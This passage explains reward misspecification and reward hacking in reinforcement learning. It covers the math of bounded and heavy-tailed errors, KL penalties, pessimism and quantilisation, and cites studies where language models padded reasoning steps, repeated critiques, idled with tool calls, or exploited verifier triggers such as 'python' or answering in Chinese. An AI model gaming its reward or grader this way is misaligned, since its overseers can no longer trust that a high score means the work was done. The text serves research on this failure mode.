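Developers of language models run into similar trouble when they use process rewards, which score each step of a model's work, with or without an outcome reward for the result. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when a step's credit is the sum of the step rewards, a model learns to write more "thinking" steps and fewer that solve the problem. The paper instead uses the minimum of the step rewards, which an extra step can never raise.

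Averaging the step scores does not solve the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many sub-steps when 40% of the reward depends on the average step score. Suppose one step in four is wrong, for an average of 0.75. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises the average to 0.95 and the total reward by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, although the answer is still wrong. Under another scheme in the same paper, models put the whole solution into a single step, so that one correct step out of one earned full marks.

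A model can also collect the same reward many times by repeating itself. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that learned to write critiques began to repeat identical ones late in training. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also found repetitive text, rising reward and falling accuracy with two existing kinds of step reward. Its own method, which ties each intermediate reward to the final outcome, avoided the problem. These results show that step rewards can accumulate without progress, but they do not show that the errors were small. A repeated critique is worth nothing, so a reward that treats it like a new one is wrong by the full value of a new critique.

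The closest parallel to endless idling comes from video editing. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with software tools. One version learned only from a score for the finished edit. Another also received a process reward from a second AI model that judged each turn, and this reward kept a fixed weight throughout training. For a third version, they phased out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

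| Training reward | Turns per task | Tool calls per task | Runs cut off by a budget | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Outcome plus fixed process reward | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Outcome plus process reward, phased out | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With the fixed weight, the model kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never delivered an edit. After update 30, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. But on the longest of the four task types, which covers sound and transitions, the fixed process reward improved the score from 0.201 to 0.239.

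The resemblance to the idling agent is partly superficial. Zhao and colleagues score each turn relative to other attempts at the same turn, so an extra turn of average quality earns nothing, whereas an extra step of idling always earns 0.02. An agent that knew its budget and maximised both rewards perfectly would also deliver the edit just before time ran out, to collect the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that the model overused behaviours that had helped earlier in training, such as visual inspection and long reasoning, until they used up its budget.

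### Rare large rewards and frequent small errors

An agent can also fail completely when its goal is valuable but rare and a small mistaken reward is always available. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct the simplest example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The designer wants the agent to reach a terminal goal, which is an end in itself, but the agent can get there only through an instrumental goal, which is just a means to it.

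| State | U | After "move" | After "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state | common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | terminal goal | instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | common state | common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the agent usually has to wait a long time in the common state before it can try for the goal again. There is no discounting, and policies compete on their average utility per step. The best policy always moves. It spends 1/ε steps in the common state on average, then one at each goal, and earns M − 1 per cycle, for an average of

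(M − 1)/(1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε).

The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, so the best policy averages 0.97 per step. If the reward R equals U except at the instrumental goal, where it is too high by x, then staying there earns −1 + x per step in R, and always moving earns (99 + x)/102. Once x exceeds 1.99, staying earns more reward, so the agent remains at the instrumental goal forever, even though this is the worst policy under U.

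An error of 1.99 is less than 2% of the range of U, which runs from −1 to 100. But it is about twice the best average that any policy can attain. The percentage can be as small as one likes:

| M | ε | Best average in U | Smallest x that causes failure | x as a share of the range of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.971 | 1.990 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.997 | 1.999 | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 0.9997 | 1.9999 | 0.020% |

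This is consistent with the regret bound, which is 2κ per step for long-run averages. The agent's loss is 0.97 + 1 = 1.97 per step. Subtracting 0.995 from every reward leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but makes the error −0.995 in two states and +0.995 in the other. This reduces κ from 1.99 to 0.995. The bound is then 1.99, so the loss is within about 1% of the maximum it allows.

Marklund and colleagues explain why a reward might be wrong in this place. People tend to reward progress, so a reward may partly reflect how promising a state is. They measure how promising a state s is by its relative value V\*(s), the total utility that the best policy is expected to earn from s onwards, beyond its long-run average. With M = 100, ε = 1/100 and V\* set to zero at the common state, V\* is 97.06 at the instrumental goal and 99.03 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal has a utility of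 −1 but a high value because the agent is one step away from earning 100.

A reward R conflates reward and value to degree β if, after positive rescaling and the addition of a constant, it equals (1−β)U + βV\*. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that even slight conflation can make an agent that maximises R average −1. For any fixed minimum degree above zero, this happens once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof requires ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means ε below 0.033 and M above 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary. With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, direct calculation shows that the agent fails once β exceeds about 0.0203.

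The paper also explains the failure geometrically, using a triangle whose corners stand for spending all one's time in the common state, at the instrumental goal or at the terminal goal. Each policy is a point in this triangle, placed according to how it divides its time. The points for all possible policies form a smaller triangle, whose corners are the policies of staying in the common state, staying at the instrumental goal and always moving. If the terminal goal is at the top, the smaller triangle is very flat, because with ε = 1/100 even the policy that always moves spends less than 1% of its time there.

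Each reward corresponds to an arrow in this picture, and the best policy is the corner farthest in the arrow's direction. Because M is large, the arrow for U points almost straight up, and the best policy is the corner for always moving. But the edge from that corner to the corner for staying at the instrumental goal is almost horizontal, so the line perpendicular to it also points almost straight up. A slight tilt of the arrow towards the instrumental goal takes it past this line, and the best policy switches to staying at the instrumental goal. When the arrow lies exactly along the line, the two policies have equal value under R, as with the near-equal roads, but their values under U differ as much as those of any two policies can.

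Theorem 3 concerns rewards learned from human choices. A person repeatedly chooses between two transitions from the same state, and tends to prefer the one that ends in a state of higher value. The learning method wrongly assumes that the choices depend only on each state's immediate reward. Given unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, it learns V\* plus a constant, which is conflation to degree 1. The agent then averages −1 for every ε between 0 and 1, if M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100, M only needs to exceed 1.0102.

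Unlike Theorem 1, this result involves a large error. With M = 100, the learned reward places the instrumental goal 97 above the common state when it should be 1 below it. Marklund and colleagues note that when the comparisons cover longer stretches of behaviour, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which is closer to the case in Theorem 1.

In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) illustrates the mistaken assumption with a robot that looks for treasure on a grid. If people's choices depended only on rewards already collected, they would be indifferent between a path towards the treasure and a path away from it if neither path reached it, but real people would choose the path towards it. An alternative method estimates reward and value separately from the same choices, so it can attribute this preference to value.

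According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is sensitive to conflation when it has some high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and some high-value states that it can visit often but whose reward is well below average. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has both kinds of state. The player has to climb a ladder to get a key, and can stand on the ladder for as long as it likes, but completing the level ends the game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The same thing can happen with a reward written by hand. In a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded intermediate targets, the agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without completing the lap.

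The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment begins with short periods of resisting a compulsion and builds up to longer ones. Curing the patient ends the therapy, so the AI receives no further reward. If the learned reward gives credit for the short periods, the AI may earn the most reward by repeating them forever.

These examples make the mechanism plausible outside the three-state model, but they do not show how common it is or how small an error can trigger it. Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

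### A test for whether the bound is useful

The regret bound rules out failure when it is smaller than the stake. Suppose every policy that the designer would call a failure is worth at least S less than the best policy in U. If

2κ/(1−γ) < S,

then an agent that maximises R loses less than S, so it cannot be following one of the failing policies. For long-run averages, the condition is 2κ < S, with S measured per step.

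The single task fails the test because S is 1 and the bound is 4. To pass at γ = 0.99, the designer would have to reduce κ from 0.02 to below 0.005. In the three-state example, with M = 100 and ε = 1/100, S is 1.97 per step and the test requires κ to be below 0.985. Failure becomes possible at κ = 0.995, so the test is almost exact in this example.

The designer has to decide what counts as failure. For the delivery robot, with κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2. If failure means waiting at the depot forever, S is 4.74, which is above the bound, so the test guarantees that the robot will not do it. If leaving every parcel on the step also counts as failure, S is only 0.71, so the test gives no guarantee, and the robot does leave every parcel on the step.

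An agent that fails the test may still behave well. At γ = 0.97, the agent in the single task finishes at once even though the bound is larger than 1. In Banerjee and Gopalan's examples, agents can also learn to choose the better action even when the errors exceed the gap between the actions. If an agent fails the test, the size of the error alone cannot rule out disaster, so the designer needs to know which actions the errors favour.

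Long tasks with a single payoff are the hardest to cover. If success is worth 1 and arrives after T steps, and failure is worth 0, then S is γᵀ and the test requires κ < γᵀ(1−γ)/2. A low γ makes the delayed payoff nearly worthless at the start, while a γ close to 1 gives errors more time to accumulate. The right-hand side is largest at γ = T/(T+1), where it is roughly 0.18/T. Even with this discount factor, κ must be below about 0.0018 for a task of 100 steps and about 0.00018 for a task of 1,000 steps.

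## Does it matter whether the error is random noise or a fixed bias?

In all the examples so far, the reward for an action in a given state is wrong by the same amount every time. Real scores also fluctuate. The delivery robot's sensor might give 0.7 for one handover and 1.1 for the next. Even large fluctuations don't change the best policy if they average to zero for every state and action. An error that repeats can change the best policy because it doesn't average out.

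### Noise that averages out

Suppose the agent receives U(s_t,a_t) + ξ_t at step t, where ξ_t is a fresh random number whose mean is zero whatever has happened so far. A policy's expected return is then

E[U(s_0,a_0) + γU(s_1,a_1) + …] + E[ξ_0 + γξ_1 + …].

The second term is zero, so every policy has the same value as it does under U, and the best policy stays the best. This holds even if individual rewards are often off by far more than κ. When rewards are noisy, κ only has to bound the error e, which is the average reward for a state and action minus U.

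Noise does slow learning. Handing over a parcel is worth 0.15 more than dropping it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the robot needs about 356 tries of each action before this gap is twice the standard error of the difference between their average rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it needs four.

Random error averages out only if it is drawn afresh each time the robot receives a reward. Suppose people rate 1,000 of a robot's deliveries and the designer trains a reward model on their ratings. If a rater's slip affects what the model learns, the model repeats the resulting error whenever the robot does the same thing. Although the slip was random, the error is now a fixed bias in the robot's reward, and training the robot for longer will not average it out.

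### A pass/fail grader

Suppose a grader passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a pass gives a reward of 1. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.6c. A model that is right with probability p gets 0.2 + 0.6p on average. The average error is +0.2 on wrong answers and −0.2 on correct ones, so κ = 0.2. The regret bound for a single answer is 2κ = 0.4, but the actual regret is zero because being right more often still raises the model's expected reward.

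Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove the general formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. If wrong answers pass with probability ρ₀ and correct ones fail with probability ρ₁, the expected reward is ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)c, where c is the probability that the answer is correct. The incentive to answer correctly remains as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ is below 1.

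Suppose that one kind of wrong answer, perhaps one with a confident opening phrase, passes 90% of the time. Always giving that answer earns 0.9, whereas always being right earns 0.8, so the trick is the best strategy. It is hard to detect from the grader's overall error rate. If the trick makes up 1% of the model's wrong answers at first, wrong answers pass 20.7% of the time instead of 20%. For a weak model, a trick that passes much less often can still be the better strategy. On questions the model gets right 30% of the time, its honest attempts earn 0.38 on average, so a trick that passes 40% of the time earns more until the model improves.

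Knowing the average error rates does not solve this. Cai, Wang and colleagues propose a correction that replaces each reward r with (r − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), where ρ₀ is the rate at which wrong answers pass and ρ₁ is the rate at which correct answers fail. With the 80/20 grader, a pass counts as 1.33 and a fail as −0.33, so correct answers average 1 and ordinary wrong answers average 0. But the trick averages 1.17, still more than a correct answer, because the correction only shifts and rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged. They acknowledge that errors that depend on an answer's content violate their assumptions.

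### Experiments with faulty graders

Researchers have studied both kinds of error in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or a second model, called the verifier, marks a language model's answers as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

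*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarises a verifier's random errors with one number, J, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. A grader that passes 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. The paper analyses GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. The expected difference between the scores of a correct and a wrong answer is then J/σ. Training therefore favours correct answers if J is positive, wrong answers if J is negative, and neither if J is zero. In this idealised analysis, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier.

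Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 15.98% when the only errors were correct programs being rejected, and 14.64% when the only errors were wrong programs being accepted. Gupta and Joshi report 20.8% for clean rewards, so the noise lowered accuracy within a fixed training budget.

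The formula may explain why false acceptances did more harm. When a model is right 15% of the time, σ is 0.21 if the verifier's only errors are false rejections and 0.44 if its only errors are false acceptances, so J/σ is about twice as large in the first case. This advantage may not last, because the paper's analysis implies that late in training, wrong answers disappear faster if the verifier never rejects a correct one.

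Gupta and Joshi report that other experiments with random errors gave mixed results. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of their training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. These errors were fixed for each question, but they acted like noise, presumably because the model could not distinguish the questions with reversed rewards from the others. Llama-3.1-8B's performance collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although J was 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model, under a fixed budget and without a common stabilising technique.

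The clearest comparison of random and repeatable errors is by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with a perfect verifier. They then introduced one kind of error at a time.

| What the verifier gets wrong | What happened |
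|---|---|
| Flips 20% or 50% of the results for correct answers, or for wrong ones, at random | Slower learning, usually to a similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | A long delay, then learning |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Accuracy stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy fell almost to zero |

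Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese to get past the verifier that rejected English, while OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

If an answer contains a trigger word, the reward is 1 whether or not the sum is right, so correct and wrong answers score the same. The model's behavior then depends on what usually accompanies the word. "Certainly" tends to introduce ordinary, mostly correct reasoning. "Python" leads to code that the model does not run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues checked whether answers containing a trigger were better or worse than average by the true standard. Triggers that were common at the start led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went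 with better ones. Rare triggers that went with worse answers mostly disappeared.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the verifier accepted numbers within a band on both sides of the right answer, accuracy stalled. When it accepted only one half of the band, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse, possibly because this pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates. The error bound κ does not predict the outcomes either, since it is 1 for both trigger words and both bands.

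Models also find such triggers in verifiers that nobody has deliberately corrupted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Yulai Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a language-model judge, and 94.26% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. But a flaw can be almost harmless if the model does not learn to exploit it. In one experiment, unit tests that passed some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

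A rising reward does not show whether the error is random noise or a fixed bias. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the share of answers it accepts rises from 50% to 70%, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises by 20 percentage points while the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 35%. In their model, reward rises while correctness falls when the correct share of accepted answers shrinks proportionally faster than total acceptance grows.

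Completely random rewards don't fit this pattern well. Although J is zero for them, they improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a standard test, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The gain mostly did not carry over to Llama and OLMo2 models. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: a side effect of the training method that amplifies the model's existing habits, test questions the model had already seen, and the strength of the model itself. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so RLVR's apparent tolerance to noise may be partly specific to Qwen.

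### Choosing the highest score favours positive errors

Fixed errors can matter even if they average to zero across the available options, because an agent that picks the highest score tends to pick an option with a positive error. Suppose n options are equally good and their errors are independent and uniform on [−κ, κ]. The errors divide this interval into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, 2κ/(n+1). The agent picks the option with the largest error, which is on average one gap below κ. Its expected error is therefore

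κ − 2κ/(n+1) = κ(n−1)/(n+1).

This is 0.33κ for two options, 0.8κ for nine and 0.98κ for 99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) credits the formula to Thrun and Schwartz, who derived it in 1993 for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the long-run value of each action and updates its estimates using the highest estimate in the next state, so the overestimates pass from state to state.

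The agent loses nothing here because the options are equally good. It can lose when one branch offers more chances for an overestimate than another, as in an example from *ADDQ* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that going left leads to one action worth 0.1, which the agent scores correctly, and going right leads to nine actions worth −0.1 each, which it scores with errors uniform on [−0.5, 0.5]. The best score on the right averages −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3 and exceeds 0.1 in 96% of cases, so the agent nearly always goes right and loses 0.2. If the errors come from reward noise that changes with each trial, the agent can reduce them by trying each action more often, but if they are part of the reward function, it keeps going right.

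*Averaged-DQN* (2016) points out that the bias from selection is larger in states where the actions have similar values. Because this bias is uneven, it can change the policy, whereas adding a constant to every score would not.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. With three options worth 0 and independent normal errors of standard deviation 1, the expected gap is 0.85. If the true values are 1 apart, the expected gap is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, and Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traces the mistake to their simulation.) They propose a Bayesian remedy in which the analyst moves each estimate towards what seemed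 plausible beforehand, then compares the options.

With normal errors, the disappointment grows with the number of equally good options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three options to 2.04 for 30 and 3.24 for 1,000. With uniform errors, it never exceeds κ. So how much a long search inflates the winning score depends on how often very large errors occur.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose that among the options, intended utility U is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is independent of U and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The reward then has variance 1.25, and U accounts for 80% of it. Because both variables are normal, an option with reward r has an expected utility of r × 1/1.25 = 0.8r. An option with a reward of 10 has an expected utility of 8, so searching for high rewards works well.

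The error could instead have the same variance but a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of values above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability shrinks roughly like 1/x³.

| Score r | Expected U, normal error | Expected U, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
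| 10 | 8.0 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 0.20 |

The two cases look alike at a score of 3. At 20, almost all of the score is error, because a normal U almost never reaches 20 but the heavy-tailed error occasionally does. Searching harder for high scores therefore makes the result worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens in general. (Their V is U here, and their U is R.) Their Theorem 5 assumes that U and the error are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that the tail of U is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the expected utility of options scoring above it then returns to the average over all options, which is what the agent would get by picking at random. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tails fall faster than any exponential. If U is independent of such an error and has no upper limit,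 expected utility grows without limit as the threshold rises.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

Developers who train language models on learned rewards usually try to limit such damage by keeping the model close to a reference policy, the model before reward training. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a chosen weight β times the model's KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence of a policy π from the reference π₀ is the average, over π's outputs, of ln(π(output)/π₀(output)). It is large when π often produces outputs that π₀ almost never produces.

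Theorem 1 shows that heavy tails defeat this penalty. Take a reference policy whose scores have a heavy tail, and let P(t) be the probability that it scores above t. Build a new policy that does so with probability c/t, and otherwise leave the relative frequencies of outputs alone. Because each of these outputs scores above t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

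(c/t) × ln[(c/t)/P(t)].

For c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy produces extreme outputs 1% of the time. If P(t) = 1/t³, the divergence is 0.16. Raising t to a million reduces the divergence to 0.0003, while the gain in reward is still about 10. If P(t) falls exponentially, as e^(−t), the divergence stays near 10 as t grows, and if the tail is normal, the divergence grows with t. Only a heavy tail, such as 1/t³, allows a large gain in reward with almost no divergence.

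Theorem 3 extends this to language models, whose reward depends on the finished text. By Theorem 2, if the tail of U is light, a policy with a tiny KL divergence has almost the same expected utility as the reference model. Together, the theorems imply that some policies have arbitrarily high reward, almost no penalty, and no more utility than the reference model. Raising β does not remove these policies, because their KL divergence can be arbitrarily close to zero. None of this requires the error to be independent of U.

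The theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow during training, which could still raise utility. They are more worried about training that caps the divergence, because a policy can then keep raising its reward through rarer and more extreme errors without increasing its divergence.

Theorem 4 shows that utility grows without limit as β shrinks if utility and error are independent and the tails are light. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the divergence multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(R/β), up to a constant. Since R = U + e, this factor is exp(U/β) × exp(e/β). If U and e are independent, weighting by exp(e/β) does not change the distribution of U. In the normal example, the mean of U rises to 1/β and the mean error to 0.25/β, so mean utility is again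 80% of mean reward.

Independence between utility and error is a strong assumption, and it is still needed when tails are light and errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which utility U is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 if U lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A score above 10 then almost always comes from a mediocre option with a large error, since the chance that a standard normal U exceeds 10 is below 10⁻²². They state that expected utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It tends to 1, because options near the top of the interval need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, but their conclusion holds because expected utility would grow without limit if the error were independent.

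To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, whereas the exploit in Theorem 1 gains a large reward with little KL divergence.

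These tests measure the tail of the reward, and only suggest that the error's tail is light too. Even a light-tailed error is not enough for safety. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising small reward models too hard reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility are dependent in those models, so that outputs with very high errors also have features people dislike.

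Two of the RLVR papers find limits to regularisation even without heavy tails. Rad and colleagues show that a KL penalty can stop a model from collapsing completely under a verifier with negative J, but cannot make the model learn the right answers. Moya and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty which uses only the policy and the verifier's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. Suppose the verifier accepts answers A and B, and one of them is wrong. Training is the same whichever one is wrong, so an update that suppresses A removes an error if A is wrong and a correct answer if B is wrong. Such a guarantee would require extra information about correctness.

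### When a bounded error acts like a heavy-tailed one

Under a uniform bound, no error exceeds κ, so the error cannot have heavy tails. An option that scores r has a utility of at least r − κ, so with κ = 0.5 a score of 10 guarantees a utility of at least 9.5.

As before, bounding the error helps only if κ is small compared with the utilities the agent can reach. If the heavy-tailed error in the table is cut off at κ = 20, a score of 10 still comes with an expected utility of about 0.42, and the bound guarantees only that utility is at least −10. The error can still produce scores higher than any option could reach through utility alone. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward always has a maximum. They still treat the reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed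 distribution fits it well over its range.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range limits the error, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it gives a trading agent no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. The error can also still be large compared with U. For wrong answers containing "python", the pass/fail reward was off by the whole range of U.

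## What if the error is small only on average?

A designer usually tests a reward on whatever behaviour is available, such as recordings of people doing the job or the outputs of a model before reward training. This behaviour is the reference policy, and the test gives an average bound, which limits the mean error over the cases the policy produces. The regret bounds in the earlier sections require a uniform bound, which limits the error in every case. The difference matters because an agent that maximises the reward stops behaving like the reference policy.

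Suppose a company tests a delivery robot's reward on recorded deliveries by human couriers. Each delivery counts as one step, and the robot is free to choose how to make it. In one of every thousand recorded deliveries, a courier throws the parcel over a fence. The company values this at 0, but the reward is 1. The reward is exact for all other deliveries, whose utilities range evenly from 0 to 1. The average error is therefore 0.001. The couriers' average utility is 0.4995 and their average reward is 0.5005, so the reward looks almost perfect. A tester who checks 1,000 random deliveries has a 37% chance of seeing no throws.

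A robot that maximises R throws every parcel over the fence, because no other delivery reaches a reward of 1. It earns a utility of 0 each time and loses almost 1 per step compared with the best ordinary deliveries. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted loss is almost 100. If 0.001 had been a uniform bound on the error, the loss could not have exceeded 2 × 0.001/0.01 = 0.2.

### Average error and coverage

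An average bound can still be used if we account for how far the new policy moves from the reference. Let the occupancy measure μ_π(s,a) be the share of its steps that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps weighted by the discount factor γ. These shares sum to 1, and the policy's value is its average score under μ_π, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). The rest of this section uses averages per step.

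Let ε be the average size of the error under the reference policy, and let C_π be the largest value of μ_π/μ_ref, the ratio of new to old visit frequency. Then

average of |e| under π = Σ μ_ref × (μ_π/μ_ref) × |e| ≤ C_π × ε.

For the robot that always throws, C_π is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the bound is 1, which equals its error. For a robot that throws 1% of its parcels and otherwise copies the couriers, C_π is 10 and the average error is 0.01.

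The three-line regret proof for the uniform bound still works with these averages. It gives a regret of at most (C + C′)ε per step, where C is the ratio for the policy that is best under R and C′ is the ratio for the policy that is best under U. Theorists say that a reference policy covers another policy well when the ratio is small. If the reference policy never visits a case, the ratio there is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, because that case was never tested.

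The average must be taken over the absolute value of the error, so that positive and negative errors cannot cancel. Suppose the couriers also leave one parcel in a thousand with a neighbour, and the reward for that is too low by 1. The errors now average zero, but the robot still throws every parcel over the fence.

### Why overestimates do more harm

In that last example, only the overestimate caused any damage. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this. Let f(x) be the true value of an option x and g(x) its estimated value. Let x\* be the truly best option and x̂ the one with the highest estimate. Their Theorem 1 is

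f(x\*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of ([f(x\*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − g(x)]) + max over x of (g(x) − f(x)).

To prove the bound, take any option x. Since x̂ has the highest estimate, g(x̂) ≥ g(x). The true value of x̂ is at least g(x̂) minus the largest overestimate, so it is also at least g(x) minus the largest overestimate. Subtracting this last quantity from f(x\*) gives the bound for x. Since x could be any option, the bound also holds for the x that makes it smallest.

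The first term is small if there is at least one good option that the estimate does not underrate by much. The second is small only if the estimate does not overrate any option by much. For the robot, the first term is almost 0, because the reward scores the best ordinary deliveries correctly, and the second is 1 because of the fence. If the reward had instead been too low by 1 on a few excellent deliveries, the robot would have chosen others that were nearly as good and lost almost nothing.

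Buckman and colleagues apply the theorem to agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. An agent that takes the recordings at face value is safe only if they contain enough information about every policy, including the bad ones. They argue that this is rare. There are far more bad policies than good ones, and the recordings leave the values of most policies uncertain. The agent will overestimate the values of some of these uncertain policies, and the policy it picks will probably be bad.

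One remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting an estimate of the uncertainty from each policy's value before choosing. If the agent subtracts a fraction α of the uncertainty, the regret bound contains 1 − α times the largest uncertainty of any policy, and 1 + α times the uncertainty of one good policy. With α = 1, the first term disappears and the agent no longer needs information about every policy, but the penalty may lead it to reject a good policy that the recordings cover poorly.

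In the courier example, suppose the designer assigns an uncertainty of 1 to throws and 0 to everything else. The penalised reward for a throw is then 0, and the robot chooses the best ordinary deliveries. If the designer instead assigns an uncertainty of 1 to every delivery, the ranking does not change and the robot keeps throwing parcels. Pessimism therefore requires the designer to know something about where the reward might be wrong. In the setting that Buckman and colleagues study, the uncertainty shrinks as the recordings grow, because the recorded rewards are right on average. But a sensor that misjudges throws will also misjudge them in every new recording.

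Another family of algorithms in the paper needs no such knowledge and penalises any departure from the recorded behaviour. However, a strong penalty makes these algorithms only imitate that behaviour, and they are not guaranteed to find the best policy even with unlimited data.

### Sampling from the top of the reference distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a method called quantilisation that caps the ratio C_π directly, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those actions at random, with probability proportional to how often the reference policy takes it.

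No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so C_π is at most 1/q, and expected harm can grow by at most that factor. With q = 10%, the factor is 10, so the couriers' average error of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.01. It does reach 0.01, because the throws have the highest rewards and all of them fall within the top 10%.

| Fraction kept, q | Share of throws | Average R | Average U |
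|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (copies the couriers) | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.4995 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.951 | 0.941 |
| 4.5% | 2.2% | 0.978 | 0.956 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.996 | 0.896 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.9998 | 0.4998 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

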